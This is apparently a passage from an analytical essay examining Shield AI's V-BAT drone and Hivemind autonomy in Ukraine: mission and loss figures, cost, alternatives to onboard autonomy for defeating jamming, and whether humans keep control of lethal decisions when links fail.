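Shield AI has also begun to put Hivemind on other companies' drones. Lythgoe described the first such project in Ukraine to Janes that September (Rozouvan, 2025, *Shield AI pairing V-BAT with strike platform made by unnamed Ukrainian company*). V-BAT finds a target and passes the data to a Ukrainian attack drone, and Shield AI expected the pair to be in service by the end of the year. Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Drones to Receive Shield AI’s Cutting-Edge Hivemind Autonomy System* reported, citing Shield AI's X account, that the company was working with a Ukrainian firm through Brave1, Ukraine's defence technology cluster. The 2026 interview with Graf mentions Iron Belly,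 a Ukrainian company, and Destinus, whose one-way attack drones also carry Hivemind.

Lythgoe said that fitting Hivemind to a new aircraft took six to eight weeks in 2025. In August 2026, Tseng said that two engineers could fit it to a one-way attack drone in under two weeks. He also said that Hivemind had flown on more than 30 types of craft, including Ukrainian one-way attack drones. Neither he nor Lythgoe has described a Ukrainian attack drone hitting anything with Hivemind aboard.

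### How many missions?

The company has published several totals that look inconsistent. It reported more than 130 sorties (single flights) by 17 April 2025. On 9 June Ryan Tseng raised this to more than 170 since August 2024, and said none of them had GPS at any point. In December Mathews reported that the company had counted more than 35 missions and more than 200 Russian targets identified in 2025.

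The first total includes training flights, and the later one probably does too. V-BAT flew 40 sorties in the 53 days between the April and June announcements, or about five a week, whereas 35 missions in a year is fewer than one a week. Some missions also take several sorties. V-BAT can stay up for about 13 hours, so the two-day operation near Zaporizhzhia must have needed more than one flight unless the crew left long gaps. The totals are therefore compatible, but the 170 sorties were not 170 combat missions. Defense Daily's *Shield AI’s V-BAT Continues Operations In Support Of Ukrainian Forces, Tseng Says* quotes Ryan Tseng's claim that "many" of those sorties ended in successful strikes on strategic assets. He gave no number, and judging by the mission count, most probably did not.

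In April 2026 the speaker in Graf's interview said that Shield AI was "conducting operations daily". That would be about ten times the previous year's rate of missions, unless he too was counting training. He also said that V-BAT had helped to destroy about half a billion dollars' worth of Russian equipment, up from the roughly $400 million Mathews had reported four months earlier. Such totals depend heavily on how each target is priced. Ryan Tseng valued the Buk from August 2024 at about $100 million, which alone would be a quarter of Mathews's figure.

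### Losses

Shield AI has not said how many V-BATs it has lost in Ukraine, and no public report describes the Russians shooting one down. This is weak evidence that the aircraft is safe, because neither the company nor the Ukrainian military has much reason to publicize losses, and the fleet is small. Mathews put the number sent at just over 16 by the end of 2025.

V-BATs have crashed elsewhere. In a June 2026 investigation summarised by DroneXL (2026), Reuters counted more than 50 V-BAT crashes in 18 months, compared with roughly 200 upgraded aircraft. Reuters interviewed 21 former employees, executives and investors, and used a whistleblower complaint and a lawsuit. It is unclear from the published summaries whether any of the crashes happened in Ukraine. If V-BATs there crashed at the same rate, a fleet of 16 would have about four crashes in 18 months. Software that defeats jamming doesn't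 prevent engine faults or bad landings, which also matter when each aircraft costs $1 million.

### The price, and who pays it

After the August mission, Ukraine asked for more than 200 V-BATs. At the usual price of about $1 million each, the order would have cost $200 million before any bulk discount, more than Shield AI's 2023 revenue of $163 million. But The Kyiv Independent's *'Battle-tested in Ukraine'* pointed out that Ukraine wanted the United States to pay. Oleksandr Kamyshin, an adviser to President Zelensky, told the Journal that "buying from outside is not the priority". By the end of 2025, Ukraine had received about a twelfth of the aircraft it had asked for. European allies had paid for most of them, and Shield AI had given four to one unit of the Unmanned Systems Forces.

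For the $1 million price of one V-BAT, Jajcay's FPV team could have flown about 2,000 sorties at $500 each, but FPV drones can't do V-BAT's job. Tseng told Defense One that the Ukrainian aircraft able to reach 60 or even 100 km could watch an area for only 10 or 15 minutes, while V-BAT could stay for eight to eleven hours. Tseng is selling V-BAT and his figures favor it, but finding a mobile launcher that spends most of the day hidden does take a long watch. Whether V-BAT is worth the price to Ukraine depends on how many such targets it finds before it is lost. The company has published figures for targets found but not for aircraft lost.

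The Kyiv Independent's article is also sceptical of the label "battle-tested". James Acuna, a former CIA officer who advises on drones from Estonia, told the paper that Ukraine had no standard test for drones, only informal trials and letters of recommendation from individual units. He described three-day packages, at 3,800 euros, that bring a foreign company, its drones and a Ukrainian unit together on a remote field. Shield AI's two-day trial on a range near Kyiv could sound similar, but reporters have seen Ukrainian documents on the company's trials, and the V-BAT later flew in combat. Acuna named Skydio and Anduril, another American defence start-up, as the worst for putting publicity ahead of substance. The paper criticised Shield AI more mildly, for heavily advertising a request for drones that Ukraine did not intend to pay for.

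In August 2026 Tseng said that many American companies had left Ukraine once the US government's "easy money" stopped, and that their lack of commitment had "pissed me off". He did not name the companies. Bryan Sardoch, an American working for the drone developer Bavovna.AI, had made a similar complaint to the Kyiv Independent in 2024. He said drone companies sold equipment to the US government, made money and did not support the Ukrainians who had to use it.

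Shield AI stayed in Ukraine, and that has been good for business. In 2025 Steele suspected that more than half of the company's sales that year were outside the United States, and Mathews credits the war with making V-BAT well known. In June 2026, Poland agreed to pay $16 million for "several" V-BATs for delivery by the end of the year, according to Breaking Defense's *Poland buys V-Bat UAVs from Shield AI for naval forces* (2026). These will fly from ships, and Shield AI's evidence for that kind of work in the war is its own brief mention of flights over the Black Sea.

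## Does the evidence show that onboard autonomy is necessary?

Tseng's best evidence for onboard autonomy is the August 2024 strike on a Buk missile system, but that mission also needed a working radio. V-BAT found the Buk about 100 km beyond the front and, according to Defense One, relayed the target data to the artillery. The Ukrainians hit the Buk before it moved. If V-BAT had instead flown the 140 km back to the launch site with a recording, the trip would have taken about an hour and three-quarters, long enough for a mobile launcher to leave.

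According to the same article, Ukraine already had drones that used onboard computing to cope with jamming, but they were suited to one-way attacks. V-BAT could also pass data quickly to a howitzer or a HIMARS crew. By the article's account, V-BAT stood out because it combined autonomy with a link that still worked under jamming.

### V-BAT's data link

The Wall Street Journal article that Hood Tech Vision reposted says the jamming stopped GPS and "most radios", so some radios may still have worked. EurAsian Times' *‘Grinding Halt’ For Russian Offensive?* offers another explanation, that V-BAT can leave the jammed area and then send its coordinates, but gives no source.

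In *Ukraine is deploying new drones to target Russian armor beyond radio horizon*, Lythgoe, Shield AI's head in Ukraine, says that on a later mission his team watched a Pantsir, a Russian air defence vehicle, for an hour and 40 minutes at 110 km beyond the front. Watching a vehicle live for that long requires a link that works most of the time. Tseng told Masters of Scale that he had followed V-BAT operations from his desk in Washington, though he didn't say where the aircraft were flying.

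In the same interview he said that GPS and communications are jammed on "every single mission in Ukraine". Both statements can be true, because jamming may block only some frequencies or only parts of a flight. If so, remote contact is difficult but possible, and Gwak may be wrong to call AI the "only answer".

V-BAT could have reported from so far away because it can fly high enough to have a clear radio path to its crew's antenna on the ground. Over flat country, that path extends about 4.1√h km from an aircraft h metres up. Covering 140 km takes an altitude of about 1,200 metres, and V-BAT can reach 5,500. A jammer near the Buk could have drowned out commands to the aircraft, but to stop its reports the Russians had to jam the crew's antenna, which was probably well behind the front and below the horizon for most jammers on the ground. V-BAT may therefore have been able to send when it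 couldn't receive. That would be the most favourable case for Tseng, with software flying the aircraft while a one-way link carried its reports.

Little is public about the equipment. In April 2025 Shield AI (2025) announced a satellite link among V-BAT's new features. ASDNews' *Shield AI Unveils V-BAT Block Upgrade Powered by Hivemind* (2025) adds that the link lets operators control missions from anywhere in the world. The announcement came eight months after the Buk mission, so it doesn't show what that aircraft carried. Shield AI's product page, *V-BAT*, lists Hivemind, satellite communications, protection against GPS jamming and a receiver for M-code, the encrypted military GPS signal, as separate options, but doesn't name a radio.

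This matters for Shield AI's comparison of the V-BATs that failed early in the war without Hivemind and those that succeeded with it in 2024. If the engineers also fitted a better radio or antenna during the eight-month redesign, the new V-BAT would have resisted jamming better even with the old software. Mathews mentions no such change, but she doesn't say the other parts stayed the same. To isolate Hivemind's effect, someone would have to fly two otherwise identical V-BATs past the same jammers, one with the software and one without.

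Shield AI came close to running that test by accident. After V-BAT flew the wrong way in August 2024, the team changed its software within a day so that it no longer needed GPS at take-off, and the next flight worked. The team is unlikely to have replaced the radio in that time, so this is good evidence that the flight worked because V-BAT could navigate without GPS. It is much weaker evidence that Hivemind can carry out a mission alone.

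### Stronger radio links

Most of the other ways to counter jamming are meant to keep a person in contact with the drone. The quick software fix that Valentine of Skydio described to the House Armed Services Committee was frequency hopping, in which the drone's radio and the controller switch channels in a shared sequence. The drones needed no new parts because software could reprogram their existing radios.

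A jammer operator who doesn't know the hopping sequence has to spread the jammer's power over every channel. If a drone is 9 km from its operator and 1 km from an equally powerful jammer, the jamming on a single channel would be 81 times as strong as the commands. Spread over 100 channels, it would be only 0.81 times as strong on each. If the drone flew half a kilometre further from its operator towards the jammer, that would rise to 3.6 times. Hopping therefore lets the drone get closer but doesn't make it immune, and a more powerful jammer would push it back again. Valentine gave no hit rates. The method is now common enough that AeroVironment's *2025 Product Catalog* (2026) advertises a hopping link on a small attack munition with a range of 30 km.

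Directional antennas also reduce the jammer's advantage. If the operator is behind the drone and the jammer is ahead, an antenna that receives signals 100 times better from the rear than from the front cancels the same 81-fold disadvantage. The antenna helps much less when both are in the same direction. Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian drones adopt focused antennas to slip by Russian detection* reports that Ukrainians use focused antennas on Vampire bomber drones and small Baton attack drones. A member of the Unmanned Systems Forces called the engineering "quite a simple task" and said that using Starlink, the American satellite internet service, is often simpler.

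A satellite link is the most serious alternative to autonomy on deep missions, because it doesn't weaken as the drone flies away from its crew. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026), a study of Ukrainian military technology, warns about the main weaknesses of satellite links, which are dependence on a single provider, restrictions on where the service works, and electronic attack. The study found that Ukrainian forces now treat poor connections as normal, combine several kinds of link and move more of the processing to the front.

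Relay drones shorten the final radio link to the attack drone. With a relay 2 km from the attack drone instead of an operator 9 km away, the jammer's advantage in the same example falls from 81 to 4. This requires a second aircraft, which the enemy can also jam or shoot down. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes crews turning ordinary FPV drones into relays by swapping the payload.

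Shield AI combines these methods with its own. In March 2026, L3Harris (2026), a large American defence contractor, described a test in which a Hivemind aircraft used information about radio signals to find safe areas to fly. The test also included a reprogrammable radio and a communications relay. Autonomy and better links seem to work best together, which makes it harder to credit either one alone.

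### Fibre-optic cable

Fibre-optic drones avoid radio jamming by sending commands and video as light through a thin glass cable that unwinds behind them. In CSIS's *The Russia-Ukraine Drone War*, a speaker named Bondar describes drones that carry 40 to 50 km of cable and have a better connection than any radio gives. The drones are also hard to find because they don't emit radio signals. A participant in CSIS's *Adapting Under Fire* said in April 2026 that medics had no reliable way to locate them when planning evacuations.

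Autonomy is not the only way to defeat jamming, at least at short range, because operators can also control drones through fibre-optic cable. Kostiuk and colleagues go further and write that fibre made the contest between drones and jammers obsolete in 2024. That overstates the case, since Euromaidan Press reports that Russia has started to deploy large jammers again.

Fibre-optic cable is heavy and has become expensive. In *Drone warfare*, tomwong001, summarising a podcast he listened to with the Ukrainian drone maker Yaroslav Azhnyuk, reports that demand from AI data centres has raised the price from $4 to $32 per kilometre. At the new price, 40 km costs $1,280, more than twice what Jajcay's FPV team spent on materials for an entire sortie. Fibre also can't do V-BAT's job, because an aircraft that circles for ten hours at 80 km/h would need 800 km of it.

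A Ukrainian colonel argued in an August interview for the US Army War College's War Room (2026) that simple, older weapons often get past electronic warfare better than modern ones.

### Cameras and terminal guidance

Valentine's other example supports Tseng on navigation, although it comes from a competitor. Skydio reused its drones' obstacle-avoidance cameras for navigation. The software compares the camera images with its predictions about 60 times a second. One drone in Ukraine flew for 40 minutes in rain, under GPS jamming and spoofing, and landed about 20 feet (6 metres) from its operator. An uncorrected accelerometer error of 0.001 g would have put its estimated position off by 28 km in that time.

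The landing is impressive, but it doesn't show how large the error was mid-flight, when a surveillance drone would be over its target. The drone may have recognised its starting point, and Valentine didn't say whether the operator helped.

Terminal guidance solves a smaller problem, which is losing the link near the ground. The pilot picks a target on the video, and software tracks it and steers the drone in if the link fails. CSIS reports that these systems could once recognise targets at 300 metres and now average 1 km in combat, or 2 km in good conditions. A drone that locks on at 1 km can fly the most heavily jammed part of many attacks without a link.

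According to CSIS, autonomous navigation, including guidance over the last stretch, raised the success rate of strikes from 10–20% to 70–80% and reduced the number of drones needed per target from eight or nine to one or two. These figures are consistent with each other, since at a 12% success rate a crew needs about eight attempts per hit on average. But the study is based on interviews with Ukrainian officials and manufacturers, and some of those manufacturers sell the software. CSIS also says that "success" often means landing within a reasonable radius, not hitting an exact point.

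Jajcay's records imply that without enemy jamming, his team's hit rate would have been about 62% instead of 43%, still short of CSIS's 70–80%. The rest of the gain would have to come from fewer pilot errors or a looser definition of success. CSIS says the software helps less skilled pilots. Terminal guidance probably raises hit rates substantially, but a fourfold gain depends on starting from a very low rate.

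### How autonomous are drones in Ukraine?

Autonomy was still rare at the end of 2024. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones that year, equal to about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million drones built. That December, Ukrainian forces attacked near the village of Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry, but people steered the machines remotely. CSIS concluded that full autonomy wasn't yet present on the battlefield, mainly because the technology wasn't good enough.

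By June 2025, Russian developers were making the bolder claim that the Tyuvik drone could use stored maps and image recognition to strike by itself after an operator chose the target (Institute for the Study of War, 2025). The Institute also reported that both armies were having trouble developing such drones.

In February 2026 Kostiuk and colleagues still found that AI mainly helped with terminal guidance, route correction and tracking, and that people kept control of lethal decisions. An American veteran serving in Ukraine's forces, call sign Jackie, told Lawfare about more advanced weapons that guide themselves and choose targets. The accounts could both be true if only a few units have such weapons.

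The strongest recent evidence for Tseng's case is Ukraine's campaign against Russian supply lines. The War Zone's *Inside Ukraine’s AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines* reports that AI-enhanced attack drones have hit trucks, fuel tankers and trains as far as 150 miles (240 km) behind the front, and have cut key roads to Crimea. But an officer from the unit that started the campaign also credited geography, telling The War Zone that Russian defences are usually densest within 50 km of the front and that Russia can't cover everything out to 300 km. If Russia also has fewer jammers farther back, a drone may be able to keep its link more easily once it has crossed the front.

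### Deep and long missions

Tseng could accept most of these alternatives and reply that they don't do V-BAT's job. In October 2024 he told the Journal that local drones often couldn't fly more than 10 or 15 miles (16 to 24 km) from the front. The longer-range Ukrainian aircraft he described to Defense One could watch an area for only minutes. The drones in the supply-line campaign now fly much farther, but they are attack drones and don't circle for hours looking for a hidden launcher.

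His reply is persuasive against fibre and short-range radio, but weaker against satellite links, which Shield AI itself now sells for V-BAT. To test whether autonomy is necessary, Shield AI could use its flight records to calculate the share of time over Russian-held territory in which a V-BAT crew has a working link. Autonomy is necessary if that share is 5%, because the aircraft has to navigate and search alone for the rest of the time. If the share is 95%, autonomy is still a good way to reduce the risk of losing a $1 million aircraft during the other 5%.

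The answer also depends on the target. Tseng told the House committee that V-BAT should build a picture of enemy targets "days, weeks, months" before a strike. If the target is a headquarters or an ammunition depot, V-BAT could do this without any link and bring the recordings home. But a Buk may leave within the hour, so V-BAT would need a link to report it in time, and autonomy alone isn't enough.

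Onboard autonomy is therefore necessary for a narrower group of missions than Tseng claims. These are flights too deep or too long to control by cable, in places where a radio or satellite link fails for long periods. An aircraft on such a flight has to navigate without GPS and keep working until contact returns. Other methods developed during the war work for most short-range attacks, and the most successful use of software is the modest task of steering the last kilometre.

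CSIS notes that target-recognition software needs constant new data from the battlefield as armies change their camouflage and decoys. This weakens Tseng's case for software, because the software has to keep up with more than changes in jamming.

### Who decides when the link is lost?

People have the least control over an attack in the missions where the case for autonomy is strongest. Tseng told Masters of Scale that the use of lethal force is "100% a human decision". In 2024 he had told MacColl that it always would be, and dismissed a change in the United States' position as "a crazy hypothetical". MacColl noted that the American military did not buy fully autonomous weapons but did not forbid companies to develop them.

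His rule is clearest for a surveillance drone. V-BAT finds a Buk, and people look at the evidence and decide whether to fire. If the link fails, they wait to decide. If the link is too weak for video and carries only coordinates and the label "Buk", a person still gives the order, but the crew has to trust the software's label.

A strike that a commander authorises before launch also fits what Tseng told Masters of Scale, that the system would help carry out the "commander's intent". Artillery has always worked this way, since nobody can recall a shell. But an attack drone that starts 40 km behind the front and flies at 150 km/h needs an hour to reach a target 110 km beyond it, and a bus may have stopped beside the target by then.

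Tseng explained why it matters that operators can change their minds late. He said that American forces called off 25 missions for every Hellfire missile they fired from a Predator, because of the risk to civilians or doubt about who was in a building. AeroVironment advertises a "wave-off" feature on its munition for the same purpose, but an operator can't wave off a drone that no longer receives commands.

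The hardest case is a one-way attack drone that must recognise its target after losing the link. If the operator has already locked it onto a particular vehicle, a person has chosen the target and the software only has to follow it. But if the order is to destroy any Pantsir in a certain valley, the software determines which object is a Pantsir and attacks it. That drone would meet the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon, which CSIS gives as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention.

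Tseng's statements don't settle whether he would allow that. He says he opposes fully autonomous weapons, but he also told Masters of Scale that systems won't make such decisions "if humans have not allowed them to do so". Read strictly, this means a person must approve each target, but a looser reading would let a person approve a type of target and an area in advance. The anti-ship Tomahawk that he cited to the Senate forum worked roughly in this looser way.

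Under the strict reading, a drone that finds a moving target but can't contact its operator would have to hold its fire, so jamming could still defeat the attack. The loose reading lets the drone strike, but relies on software to tell a Pantsir from a fuel truck. Lythgoe's account suggests that this is a practical problem as well as a moral one. In more than a hundred cases, his team couldn't find a Ukrainian attack drone able to reach a target in time. According to the article, many drones with enough range also can't be trusted to identify targets without a pilot.

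Shield AI's project to pair V-BAT with a Ukrainian attack drone, which Lythgoe described to Rozouvan, could leave the decision to strike with a person. V-BAT could keep watching the target while the person decides, then pass the order to the attack drone over a short link that is harder to jam. Communications would still need to work at the moment of the strike.
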